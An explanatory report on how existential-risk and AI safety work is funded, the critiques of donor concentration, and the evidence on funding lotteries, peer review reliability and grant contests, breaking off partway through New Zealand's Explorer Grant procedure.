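# Lotteries, regranting, community voting and public money as alternatives for funding existential-risk work

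## Who funds existential-risk work, and what do critics want changed?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. People who work on these risks try to make advanced AI safe, prevent engineered pandemics, reduce the chance of nuclear war, or work out which catastrophes a civilisation could not recover from. Hardly any of this work earns an income, so it depends on grants, and a few very rich donors supply most of the private money. Many of these donors are close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

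People who work on existential risk have complained for years about how the field is funded. Some want lotteries to pick grant winners, some want more people to control budgets, and others want votes or public research councils to decide. Judging these proposals requires knowing roughly how the money is distributed today.

### Where the money comes from

The most recent figures are for AI safety. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its public listings for 2025 show 226 grants worth about $400 million for AI safety and closely related risks. Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, directed about $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million of Jaan Tallinn's technology fortune. It used the S-process, which combines several recommenders'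 valuations into one set of grants.

Smaller funders matter out of proportion to their budgets because they fund individuals and new projects. Manifund, an open platform that publishes its grants, spent about $6 million on 234 grants in 2025, more grants than Coefficient Giving made. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, now gives perhaps $3 million a year, less than in the past. It is in transition and has not published a payout report for a long time.

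| Funder (AI safety only, rough figures) | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic (a Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20M |

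Including a few smaller funders, the 2025 total is roughly $550 million. Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of that, Longview's donors 11 percent and the Survival and Flourishing Fund 6 percent. These are best guesses from grant pages, job advertisements and announcements, and some money is counted twice because large funders also give to small ones. The 2026 figures are even less certain. Longview's, for instance, doubles the growth it reported for the first half of the year. If the estimates hold, Coefficient Giving's share will fall to about 56 percent, but the top three funders together will still supply nearly 90 percent of the total.

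One of those three, the OpenAI Foundation, is new. It owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI. Its $250 million "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of that money bears on existential risk. Lightcone Commons is also new, but its first donors include existing funders such as Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund.

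The biggest unknown is how much will come from the staff of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, many of whom hold shares that they may soon be able to sell and give away. A forum post adapted from the Substack *Funding Anthropalypse* estimates that more than $37 billion from the two companies could become available for giving within a year. This is one blogger's figure for every cause these people might support, and it deserves little weight as a forecast. The post also advises charities to win over the evaluators and donors whom lab staff already trust. If thousands of new donors all followed the same few advisers, the money would come from many more people, but those advisers would still shape most of the decisions.

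The clearest breakdown for the other fields is older. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) added up Open Philanthropy's grants to December 2021 and found $196 million for risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks in general. Biosecurity received about 30 percent of the combined total. Their breakdown gives no separate figure for nuclear risk, whose private funders have traditionally been older peace and security foundations. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest, announced in 2021 that it would leave the nuclear field.

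General existential-risk research has depended on the same few people from the start. Cremer and Kemp recorded that the Future of Life Institute began with $10 million from Elon Musk and later ran a $25 million AI safety programme with support from the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin. Tallinn co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Musk sat on its advisory board. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, received money from Musk and over $14 million from Open Philanthropy.

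### The critics' argument

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre, so they were writing about their own employers' funders. Their paper is mostly about ideas, and in it they attack what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three views: that posthuman ways of living are worth pursuing, that the right act is the one that maximises total well-being across everyone who will ever exist, and that effects on the far future can outweigh almost anything in the present. The book version, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), has the same structure.

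Billionaires and millionaires provide a disproportionate share of the funding for existential-risk work, and they often hold advisory posts in the field. Cremer and Kemp wrote that the techno-utopian approach appears to resonate with these funders. Their example was Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, whose essays on "the most important century" closely echo that approach. Researchers with a different outlook therefore have few other sources of funding.

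On the techno-utopian view, dangerous technologies are more or less inevitable, so the natural research topic is how to develop protective ones first. Researchers rarely study bans and moratoria. They also take hazards such as AI, pandemics and asteroids one at a time and ask whether each could kill everyone. Scholars of disaster risk would instead ask how a shock spreads through a society that is already fragile. Climate change looks minor under the first approach, but less so under the second.

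Critics also question the field's values. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who first formalised the concept of existential risk, defined it partly as a failure to reach technological maturity. By that definition, a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technical progress counts as an existential catastrophe, as does extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would agree. They cited a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians, and another in which 90 percent of 760 transhumanists were men. Every way of reducing risk carries its own risks, so somebody has to decide which are worth taking. Cremer and Kemp argued that a small group with unusual values should not make that decision for humanity.

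Besides fairness, they argued that including more people leads to better decisions. They drew on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a more uniform group of individually better ones, and on Hélène Landemore's argument that inclusive democracies will, on average, choose better than the wise few. This part of the paper would matter most to a donor who cares only about results, but it is fragile. Diversity helps when people err in different directions, and the public may well err in the same direction on a question such as the odds of an engineered pandemic.

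Cremer made the last charge, about criticism, outside the paper. In a forum post, also titled *Democratising Risk* (2021), she wrote that the paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that some senior scholars tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend key funders. They also told her and her co-author privately that critics of the movement's central figures might be unable to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. "We don't know if these concerns are warranted," she added. She thinks the fear itself does damage, whether or not any funder would refuse critics money.

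Funders responded quickly. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, offered in a comment on the post to help pay for critical work. Someone replying for Open Philanthropy said that whoever had warned the pair did not speak for it, and the head of EA Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund, invited critics to apply. One commenter raised a harder problem. A funder may surely stop paying for bad arguments, but a funder who shares the prevailing outlook has to rely on that outlook when judging whether an attack on it is bad or merely unwelcome.

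About ten anonymous members of the movement, who signed as ConcernedEAs, took up the argument in January 2023 with *Doing EA Better*. Two months earlier, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed, along with the foundation of its owner, Sam Bankman-Fried, whom the field had hoped would be a major source of money. The post accepted that funders' assurances were sincere but said its writers still would not rely on them, because few deep critiques seemed to win grants, grantmakers had similar backgrounds and opinions, and word travelled fast in a small social circle. It noted that about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's staff had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy funded, and that in 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund disclosed grants to housemates and friends of its own grantmakers. It also noted that the movement's priorities, especially AI, closely matched the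 interests of people who had made their fortunes in computing.

The figures clearly show that the money is concentrated, but the causal claim is much weaker. Bostrom published his founding papers in 2002 and 2003, years before Moskovitz and Tuna started their foundation, so these donors cannot have produced the techno-utopian approach. At most they selected it and helped it grow. The evidence that criticism has been chilled consists of private conversations and anonymous testimony, which is what one would expect if the chill were real but is very hard to check.

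Since 2021, Tallinn's stated priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund have also come to include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI, which is close to the kind of question that Cremer and Kemp found neglected. This can be read as refuting the charge of narrowness, but the topic gained this large funder through one man's decision.

### What they asked for

Cremer's post packed its reforms into a single paragraph. She expanded them in *EA Structural Reforms*, a draft that she circulated among funders after they said they wanted to support critical work. *Doing EA Better* took over much of that plan and added to it. The demands that bear on funding are these:

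- Break up the big funding bodies into smaller independent ones. *Doing EA Better* wanted this within three years.
- Make each organisation cut its reliance on effective-altruist money by half within five years, so that it has to convince outsiders of the quality of its work.
- Make funding decisions collectively within five years. Cremer would begin with small pots in a "safe" cause area, try several decision methods side by side, and always give subject experts suitable weight. Meanwhile random samples of the movement's members would review the decisions of one existing committee.
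- Have donors commit a large part of their wealth to trusts that the movement's own bodies control.
- Publish conflicts of interest and funding sources, and protect whistleblowers.
- Pay for opposition. Cremer floated a counter-foundation with a guaranteed minimum budget, though she listed it among the ideas she was less sure of.

*Doing EA Better* also called for part of the funds to be allocated by lottery among proposals that pass a first screening. It also recommended assemblies of randomly chosen members for large strategic questions, including the broad division of money. The lottery would replace judgement with chance at the last step, whereas the assemblies would use chance only to choose who makes the judgement.

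The two sets of demands differ a good deal in scope. Cremer's small trial pots would cost a donor almost nothing and might provide some lessons. Handing most of a fortune to a trust is irreversible, and nobody had tested the bodies that would receive the money.

### The funders' defence

The bluntest reply, *The EA community does not own its donors' money* (2023), appeared within days. It argued that Karnofsky, his colleague Alexander Berger and their staff choose grants much better than almost anyone else in the movement, and certainly better than a randomly selected group would. Specialists spend years on these questions, and most members learn about them by reading what the specialists write. The post also warned that demands for control would scare off new donors, but conceded that EA Funds, as more of a community project, could reasonably take more input from members.

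The claim about specialists is plausible, but the post cites no track record to support it, only the remark "This seems obvious". Neither the critics nor the defenders compared the results of grants chosen in different ways.

Moskovitz joined the discussion under the post with a more practical objection. He had seriously considered Cremer's proposal but dropped it because he could not say who would get a vote. He asked Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at the software company Asana, who had since become an advocate of government by lot. Rosenstein answered that an electorate works if it consists of the people who live in a place or of everyone on Earth, but hardly works otherwise. If membership is any looser, outsiders can sign up and capture the money. Moskovitz did not think membership fees would deter them, given the sums at stake.

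He also feared that a vote would favour popular causes. He pointed to a climate fund that ranked at the top of a giving platform close to the movement, although climate change is far from neglected. A platform's ranking is weak evidence of how an informed electorate would vote, but the general worry is sound. Private donors often justify their freedom by hits-based giving, which means accepting many failed grants for a few very large successes, and the most successful grants, such as the early ones for AI safety, may look odd to a committee beforehand.

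In a comment in the same discussion, Berger said he did not see why democratic principles would give power to a self-selected movement rather than to everyone. He found the practical case for "empowering more decision-makers" more persuasive, but thought it supported regranting or forecasting tournaments more than votes.

Speed is the remaining defence. The *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* cites a guess by EA Funds staff that ordinary charitable funders take three to six months to decide, and that the Long-Term Future Fund, at about two months, is faster than most academic grants. Manifund claims it can pay a grantee within a week of a recommendation. Both organisations are describing their own performance, but a deliberation phase followed by a vote would still struggle to match either, and a researcher between contracts may not be able to wait.

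### Five alternatives, three aims

The proposals that people have actually tried or studied fall into five kinds.

- A funding lottery picks some or all grant recipients at random, nearly always after a quality check.
- A donor lottery pools the gifts of several donors and lets one of them, drawn with odds proportional to the gift, recommend where the whole pot goes.
- Regranting gives independent people, called regrantors, a budget that they can grant largely at their own discretion.
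- Participatory grantmaking lets people other than the donor and the donor's staff decide who gets money, for example by a community vote or a citizens' panel.
- Public funding moves the decision to a research council, which spends tax money and usually relies on review by other scientists.

Advocates of lotteries, regranting, community voting and public money tend to recommend them as ways to pick better projects, spend less effort on selection, and make researchers less dependent on one donor's views, all at once. A lot of the argument goes wrong by combining these aims, because a scheme can serve one of them and do nothing for the others, or set them back.

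If Coefficient Giving ran a funding lottery among proposals its staff had screened, reviewers could save a good deal of time. Applicants would depend on Coefficient Giving as much as before, since the same people would set the bar. Whether the projects would be any better depends on how much the staff can tell about proposals above that bar. Cremer's rule that organisations must halve their reliance on the movement's money would, by contrast, make them more independent, but they would have to submit many more applications to many more funders.

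The aims also need different evidence. Saved effort is easy to measure by counting the hours that applicants and reviewers spend. Whether projects are better is much harder to measure, because a catastrophe that did not happen leaves little evidence of who prevented it. A fair test of independence is how many separate people would have to refuse funding before a researcher had to stop. Counting organisations can overstate this number because, as *Doing EA Better* pointed out, many smaller grantmakers drew much of their money from Open Philanthropy. Regranting has the same weakness when one donor funds all the regrantors.

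In the dispute of 2021 to 2023, critics wanted independence and argued that it would lead to better choices. Their opponents responded almost entirely to the claim about better choices. One participant in the debate over donors' money suggested that both sides could be right. Democratic institutions might have worse flaws than the existing ones and still be worth running alongside them, because they would fund important critical work that the existing ones miss. Another participant replied that this would not work if the new institutions missed the same things.

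For some work, the funder's independence matters even if the funder chooses grants well. *Moving Toward More Concrete Proposals for Reform* gives the example of research on power, governance and transparency within the movement. Large donors have a conflict of interest in deciding whether their own power should be studied, so the essay recommends that small and mid-sized donors pay for that research instead.

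## When could drawing lots beat choosing?

Drawing lots for grants will fund some worse projects than good judges would have picked. The better the judges, the greater this loss, and it is close to zero if they are guessing. Defenders of the existing funders thought it obvious that their staff choose well, while advocates of lotteries tend to doubt that anyone can predict which projects will succeed. Researchers have spent decades measuring how well experts choose, but nearly always at public funders of science.

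### The price of a draw

Suppose 1,000 proposals compete for 100 grants. Their true quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and reviewers' scores correlate 0.3 with quality. (A correlation of 0 would make the scores worthless, and 1 would make them perfect.)

If the funder pays for the 100 proposals with the best scores, their quality is on average 0.53 standard deviations above the average applicant's. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, and multiplying by the correlation between score and quality gives 0.3 × 1.755 = 0.53. If the funder instead draws 100 winners at random from the 300 best-scoring proposals, the figure falls to 0.35, because the top 30 percent average 1.159 standard deviations above the mean and 0.3 × 1.159 = 0.35. A pure lottery among all 1,000 gives, on average, no improvement over the average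 applicant.

Drawing lots among the top 300 loses a third of the gain from choosing. That fraction stays the same however good the reviewers are, because the correlation multiplies both the loss and the gain, but the absolute loss grows with their skill. The loss also depends on how unequal projects are in value. Danielle Li and Leila Agha assembled a large set of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for their 2015 paper *Big names or big ideas*, reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* The average grant collected 291 citations and the median grant 116. The last column below assumes a lognormal distribution of project value that is about as lopsided as these citation counts.

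| Correlation of scores with quality | Fund the top 10% | Draw a third of the top 30% | Value lost by drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 21% |
| 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 36% |

(The two middle columns give quality in standard deviations above the average applicant.)

At a correlation of 0.3, drawing lots among the top 30 percent loses about a fifth of the value of the grants, and a pure lottery loses nearly half. A lottery has to make up for that loss through saved effort, less bias or more variety. This looks feasible at 0.1 and very hard at 0.6, so the case for a lottery depends heavily on which correlation is realistic.

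### Do reviewers agree with each other?

The most quoted evidence against reviewers comes from a simulation of the NIH's review process. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers rate and criticise the same 25 applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers about the applications' quality. The outcome appeared to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

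According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent in turning the weaknesses they had listed into a score, but some deducted more than others. A list of flaws that one reviewer thought minor would lead another to give the application a poor score.

Discussion among reviewers doesn't seem to help much. In an earlier analysis from the same project, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. Before discussion, alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, reviewers on the same panel agreed much more (0.67), but different panels agreed no more than chance would predict (−0.05).

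Some writers have cited the zero as proof that peer review is completely arbitrary. This goes too far, because all 25 applications were good enough to have won NIH funding. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, explained why that matters. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals, as opposed to disagreement about the same proposal:

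reliability of one reviewer = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance between proposals and σ² is the variance of reviewers' errors. If every proposal in the sample is strong, τ² is small and reliability falls towards zero, even if reviewers' errors are no larger than usual. Averaging the scores of n reviewers replaces σ² with σ²/n, which is why panels are more reliable than individuals.

Erosheva and colleagues then used two sets of scores that covered weak proposals as well as strong ones, one for 2,076 NIH applications and the other for 72 applications that the American Institute of Biological Sciences reviewed. A single reviewer's scores had a reliability of 0.34 in the first set and 0.37 in the second. Averaging three reviewers' scores raised this to 0.61 and 0.64, which counts as good by a common rule of thumb. But when the researchers kept only the top two-thirds of proposals, the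 reliability estimates dropped to zero.

This supports using peer review as a filter, but it gives much less support for using it to rank strong proposals, which a threshold lottery would leave to chance. The reliability estimates of zero do exaggerate the problem somewhat. Erosheva and colleagues identified the top proposals by their average scores and then tested agreement among those same scores. Selecting proposals this way itself removes much of the difference between them. The 25 applications in the simulation don't have that flaw, since real NIH panels had selected them earlier, but the sample is small and compatible with a true reliability of up to 0.14.

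*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable 81 to 82 percent of the time for poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent of the time for those with top scores. Some of the gap arises because the cut-off fell between "excellent" and "good", where a small difference in taste changes the verdict. Surprisingly, pairs with greater expertise in the subject agreed no more often.

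By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who judged a large European Union programme, even before they met to discuss. The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), found moderate reliability, with averages from 0.50 to 0.65, in 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Only about 3 percent of the disagreement came from reviewers who habitually differed from the others. Most of it was specific to particular applications or had no identifiable source, so replacing or retraining reviewers would change little. More reviewers would help, but at the reliabilities that earlier studies found for single reviewers, a funder would need between 6 and 15 per application to reach the level that Hesselberg and colleagues call good.

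Few people who give grants for existential-risk work could find 15 qualified reviewers for each proposal.

### How many decisions turn on chance?

A funder may care less about reliability coefficients than about how many applicants would have got a different decision from a slightly different panel. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, worked this out for 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. Each proposal went to one of 45 panels of 7 to 13 members, and 620 proposals (23 percent) were funded.

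For each proposal they drew repeatedly from the scores that panel members had actually given, with replacement, so that some members counted twice and others dropped out. Each draw produced a slightly different imaginary panel and a new ranking. They then checked on which side of the funding line, the point where the budget runs out, each proposal landed:

- 255 proposals (9 percent) always won.
- 788 (29 percent) sometimes won.
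- 1,662 (61 percent) never won.

Of the 620 proposals that won funding, 59 percent would have lost in at least some of the rankings. This figure can overstate the role of chance, because it includes any winner whose range of ranks straddled the funding line, even one that very rarely fell below it. On the other hand, panel members heard the same two colleagues present each proposal and discussed it together, so their scores were not independent. Graves and colleagues therefore expected two separate panels to differ more than their calculation suggested.

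A pure lottery would have given most of its money to the 61 percent of proposals that experts ranked too low to fund, however the panel was reshuffled. For this reason, nearly all serious plans for funding lotteries keep some quality check.

### Do good scores predict good results?

Reviewers could agree perfectly and still all be wrong. Agreement only sets an upper limit on accuracy, since the correlation between scores and true quality cannot exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. With a reliability of 0.61, that limit is 0.78, so reviewers could be doing anything from guessing to judging very well. Finding out how well they judge requires tracking what the grants achieved.

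Li and Agha studied 137,215 NIH project grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. The NIH gives each application a percentile score, where 0 is best, and mostly funds them in that order. Li and Agha counted the publications, citations and patents that each grant led to. They compared grants that the same committee had scored in the same year, and controlled for the applicant's earlier publications, earlier grants, degrees, experience and institution. Without those controls, a committee that ignored the proposals and favored famous applicants would have looked like a good judge of research.

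Among funded grants, a score about 10 points worse (one standard deviation) was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer publications, and 22 percent fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1 percent of their year. Scores mattered most among the best-rated grants. Grants near the 0th percentile, the best possible score, averaged twice as many of these top papers as grants around the 10th, while grants at the 20th and 30th percentiles averaged almost the same number.

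Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They pointed out that Li and Agha's sample included grants with scores that would have no chance of funding today, and restricted it to the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better. Within that group, the score explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations. Given one grant with above-median citations and one with below-median citations, guessing from the scores which was which would be right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17 percent produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers only identify the top 20 percent of applications, and that a draw or the agency's priorities determine which of those are funded.

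These results are mostly compatible. Fang and colleagues also report that citations fell by 9.6 for each point of score, so a ten-point difference corresponds to 96 citations, about a third of the average in the full sample. The score explains so little because grants with identical scores range from no citations to thousands. The 1 percent is the relevant figure for an applicant who wants to know whether the panel judged one project correctly, but a funder who makes hundreds of grants should care about the average, which the scores do help predict. The 96 citations overstate the reviewers' skill because the comparison doesn't adjust for applicants' reputations. Li and Agha's 15 percent does, and it is still large enough to be useful.

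The data also give a rough idea of the correlation in the worked example. Explaining just under 1 percent of the variation means a correlation of about 0.09 within the top fifth of applications. That figure understates how much reviewers can detect, because it leaves out the other four-fifths. If scores and outcomes were normally distributed, the correlation among all applicants would be slightly under 0.2. Citations are a poor measure of quality, which suggests that the correlation with quality itself is higher. But reviewers and the scientists who cite the work may share the same prejudices, which would make it lower. A correlation of 0.3 is only a defensible guess.

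Nobody knows what the rejected applicants would have done with the money, which is a large gap in this evidence. Li and Agha thought it unlikely that the NIH systematically turns away the best ideas, since among the projects it funded, those with better scores tended to produce more top papers. This is reasonable, but their data cover only funded projects, so an idea so unusual that every reviewer marks it down would not appear in them.

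The evidence on existential-risk grants is far thinner. The nearest thing to a track record is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), in which Nuño Sempere looked up what had become of projects the fund had supported. He worked from public information and did not contact the grantees, partly to keep the cost down and partly to see how much an outsider could find out. Much of the work was hard to judge from outside, since a grantee who published nothing may have failed or may have been doing something useful that wasn't public.

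Even a complete tally of the Long-Term Future Fund's successes and failures would not show that it chose well, because a high success rate could also come from a strong pool of applicants. Telling these apart requires either comparing grantees with people the fund turned down or checking whether the grants its managers liked best did best. The fund would have been well placed to run the second test, since its *April 2019* (2019) report says managers chose that round's 21 grants, worth $875,150, through a mixture of independent votes and discussion. One round has too few grants for a comparison of votes with later results to give a precise answer, but several years of rounds might.

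### What applicants spend on competing

Advocates of lotteries can calculate saved effort more easily than any other benefit. Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom argued in 2019 that lotteries save effort, using a model that treats grant applications as a contest. Only an applicant's position relative to the others counts in such a contest, so if everyone spends another week polishing their applications, they lose that week without changing the ranking.

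The economist Kyle Myers works through the basic logic in a version that can be solved by hand. Myers (2024), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, starts with n equally good scientists and one grant that is worth v to whoever wins it. Each scientist's chance of winning is their share of everyone's total effort, and each unit of effort costs c. The best response for all of them is to put in

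x = v(n − 1) / (cn²)

The n scientists' total effort is equivalent to v(n − 1)/n, where v is what the grant is worth to the winner. That is half the grant's worth with two applicants and 90 percent with ten. A lottery would have picked an equally good winner without that effort.

This version favours the lottery because it assumes the scientists are identical, so a reviewer has no differences to find. It also measures waste against the grant's value to the scientist, which is much less than its value to everyone else. If society gains ten times as much as the winner does, the effort of ten applicants uses up only 9 percent of the total gain.

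In Gross and Bergstrom's full model the scientists differ. Each has one idea of value v, known only to its owner, and decides how good a proposal to write. Reviewers rank the proposals with some error and the funder pays for the top share. A scientist picks the proposal quality x that maximises

v · η(x) − (1 − k) · c(v, x)

where η(x) is the chance that a proposal of quality x wins, c(v, x) is the cost of writing it, and k is the fraction of the cost that the scientist gets back regardless of the result, for instance because writing the proposal clarified the idea. Here competition does achieve something, since scientists with better ideas have more reason to write good proposals. But as the success rate falls, applicants spend more on each grant that the funder awards, and when few can win, their wasted effort can rival the value of the research.

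The result on lotteries is that a draw delivers the same net value per grant as an ordinary contest that funds everyone who qualified for the draw. If a funder can afford 10 percent of proposals and draws them from the top 30 percent, each grant yields the same net value as it would in a contest with a 30 percent success rate. This is because a place in the draw is worth only a third of a grant, so applicants will put only a third as much effort into getting one. The funded projects are weaker on average, as in the worked example, and the lottery is worthwhile if the effort saved outweighs that loss.

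A survey by Graves and colleagues gives a sense of the saving in practice. The 42 lead investigators they asked in Brisbane had spent a median of 22 working days on each proposal, which comes to about 180 years of work across all 2,983 submissions in 2009. The whole exercise cost 47.9 million Australian dollars, and applicants bore 85 percent of that. Their share equalled roughly 11 percent of the scheme's budget of about 359 million dollars.

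Suppose a draw from the top 30 percent eliminated all application work. The 11 percent saved would offset the 8 percent loss shown in the table above for a correlation of 0.1, but only about half of the 21 percent loss for 0.3. The actual saving would be smaller, because applicants would still have to clear the bar. The comparison assumes that an hour of a researcher's time is worth what it costs, and it relies on a small survey, but it suggests that saved effort alone justifies a threshold lottery only if reviewers are very poor judges. Only real lotteries can show whether applicants write less when a draw decides.

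A shorter application form could also save the same hours while still letting funders choose between proposals. The Australian applications ran to between 70 and 120 pages, of which the research plan took up nine. Cutting the form would have saved time for every applicant, including the 61 percent who had no chance of funding. Existential-risk funders often ask for much less paperwork than research councils do, so a lottery would save less time there.

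### Is the effort really wasted?

The main reply to the contest models is that writing a proposal is partly research. Myers adds this to the simple model by letting each unit of effort produce a benefit w for society. The contest then beats the lottery whenever w is larger than c, that is, when the work in a proposal is worth more to society than what the applicant gives up to do it.

That may happen quite often. In an earlier survey, scientists in US federal grant competitions reported that about 38 percent of their time on proposals contributed directly to their scholarship. If the remaining 62 percent is worthless, the useful part has to be worth at least 2.6 times the value of the time it took for the contest to be worthwhile. Many economists think that the social value of science is much more than 2.6 times what scientists earn from it. But the argument also assumes that without the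 contest, the scientists would not have spent the time on equally good research.

Myers tried to test this by surveying US professors about how they expected to spend the next five years. The 2,640 he analysed expected to spend about 7 hours a week raising money and 20 on research. Those with 10 percent more teaching, administration and other duties planned roughly 3 percent less research. Those who expected to spend more time raising money planned no less research than others, after he adjusted for the money they expected to get. His most pessimistic estimate was that an hour less of fundraising would remove 23 minutes of scientific work done for the proposal and add about 12 minutes of research elsewhere. That would be a net loss of about 11 minutes of scientific work, and would leave the professor more than half an hour for other things.

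Only 3 percent of the professors Myers invited completed the survey, and their answers are busy people's forecasts of how they will spend their time. Someone with an exciting idea may plan to do more of everything, which would hide the time that writing grants takes away from other work. Myers used statistical controls to reduce this problem but says they cannot eliminate it.

*Simply Applying for a Competitive Grant is a Win* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2018) compared researchers who applied to SINERGIA, a Swiss programme for teams from different disciplines, with similar researchers who did not. Over the next five years the applicants published 43 percent more papers, in slightly more prominent journals, and drew on a wider range of literature. Citations to their work fell by 33 percent, perhaps because they had moved into unfamiliar fields. Winning the grant made no significant difference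 to any of these outcomes, though winners were more likely to write papers with their co-applicants.

These results don't show that funders can improve research just by making people apply. Researchers who are about to start something new with colleagues are the most likely to enter such a programme, and matching them with others on past performance doesn't account for that. SINERGIA also required very little administration, so most of the work of applying was scientific, which Ayoubi and colleagues suspected partly explained their results. Writing an unsuccessful application may well be worthwhile if it mainly involves thinking through the project, but probably not if it involves preparing a hundred pages of supporting documents.

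### Variety and bias

Even if a lottery does worse than choosing on each individual grant, it could do better over time by supporting a wider range of ideas. Shahar Avin, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued for lotteries in his *Aeon* article *Science funding is a gamble so let's give out money by lottery*. He based the argument on a computer simulation, which he described in *Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration*.

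The simulation treats a field of research as a landscape. Each point is a possible approach to a topic, and its height represents how important the results would be. Scientists start at different points, investigate them, and move uphill to the best approach they can see nearby. A central funder can support only some scientists at a time, so it needs a rule for deciding who continues.

Avin compared several funding rules, including picking proposals at random. An all-knowing funder would pick the highest points on the landscape, but real reviewers know only the ground that someone has already explored. He therefore modelled peer review as choosing the best proposals within the explored area. The landscape can also change as work goes on, because a discovery is worth less the second time someone makes it, and a breakthrough can raise the importance of approaches that looked dull before.

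In the simulation, peer reviewers kept sending scientists to promising areas they already knew about, which worked well when there was little else to find. When the simulated landscape was large, random selection did better because it kept some scientists working in areas that no reviewer could have assessed.

The result follows fairly directly from the assumption that reviewers cannot judge ideas outside explored territory. Real reviewers can reason by analogy, and a grantmaker who practises hits-based giving may deliberately look for odd proposals. A bad grant in the simulation also wastes only money and a scientist's time, whereas a careless project on engineered pathogens could do harm. The argument is weak where experts already know the subject well, and strongest for early, exploratory work in a field whose funders share a similar picture of what matters, which is close to what critics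 say about existential risk.

A draw could also reduce bias, because it gives every entrant the same chance. When a panel has to turn down many excellent proposals, small things decide which ones get funded, and these may favour experienced, well-connected and male applicants. Fang and Casadevall described the American system as "in essence a lottery without the benefit of being random", a remark that Matthias Egger took up in *Random selection for science funding* when he was head of the research council at the Swiss National Science Foundation.

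The evidence on how much bias a lottery would remove is mixed. Fang and colleagues cite a statistical analysis of 18,959 NIH applications in which reviewer bias influenced as many as a quarter of decisions. But if the problem is that some reviewers are harsher than others, a funder can adjust their scores and still choose by rank. In Li and Agha's data, most of the link between scores and results remained after controlling for the applicant's record and institution, which would be surprising if panels mainly rewarded prestige.

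Critics of existential-risk funding complain of bias from a shared outlook, and that outlook still affects screening when grants are awarded by draw. If staff consider research on banning a technology naive, they will exclude it before the draw.

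## What happens when every proposal above a quality bar enters a draw?

In a threshold lottery, reviewers judge only whether a proposal is good enough, and every proposal that clears the bar then has the same chance of winning. The most useful reports on these lotteries come from New Zealand's Health Research Council, the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany, and a very small trial at the University of Leeds. All four funded academics, and none focused on existential risk.

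### How New Zealand runs its draw

The Health Research Council is New Zealand's main public funder of health research. In 2013 it became the first major government agency to award research money by lottery, through its Explorer Grants for unconventional, early-stage ideas. The grants account for only 2 percent of the council's yearly spending, according to *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020).

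The current procedure comes from the Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025). Applicants have one page for a summary, three to explain why the idea could transform its field, two to show that the plan is workable and one on how it would advance Māori health, plus 300 words on impact. They may not name themselves or their institution, so they describe their skills and facilities in general terms. Only winners have to draw up a budget. Selection then goes as follows:

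1. Council staff check that the applicant's institution supports the proposal and that it has the right format. They withdraw anything outside the round's scope.
2. Three members of a committee of about 13 read the proposal online, each on their own. They decide whether it is potentially transformative, whether it is viable, and whether it is likely to advance Māori health. They do not rank proposals.
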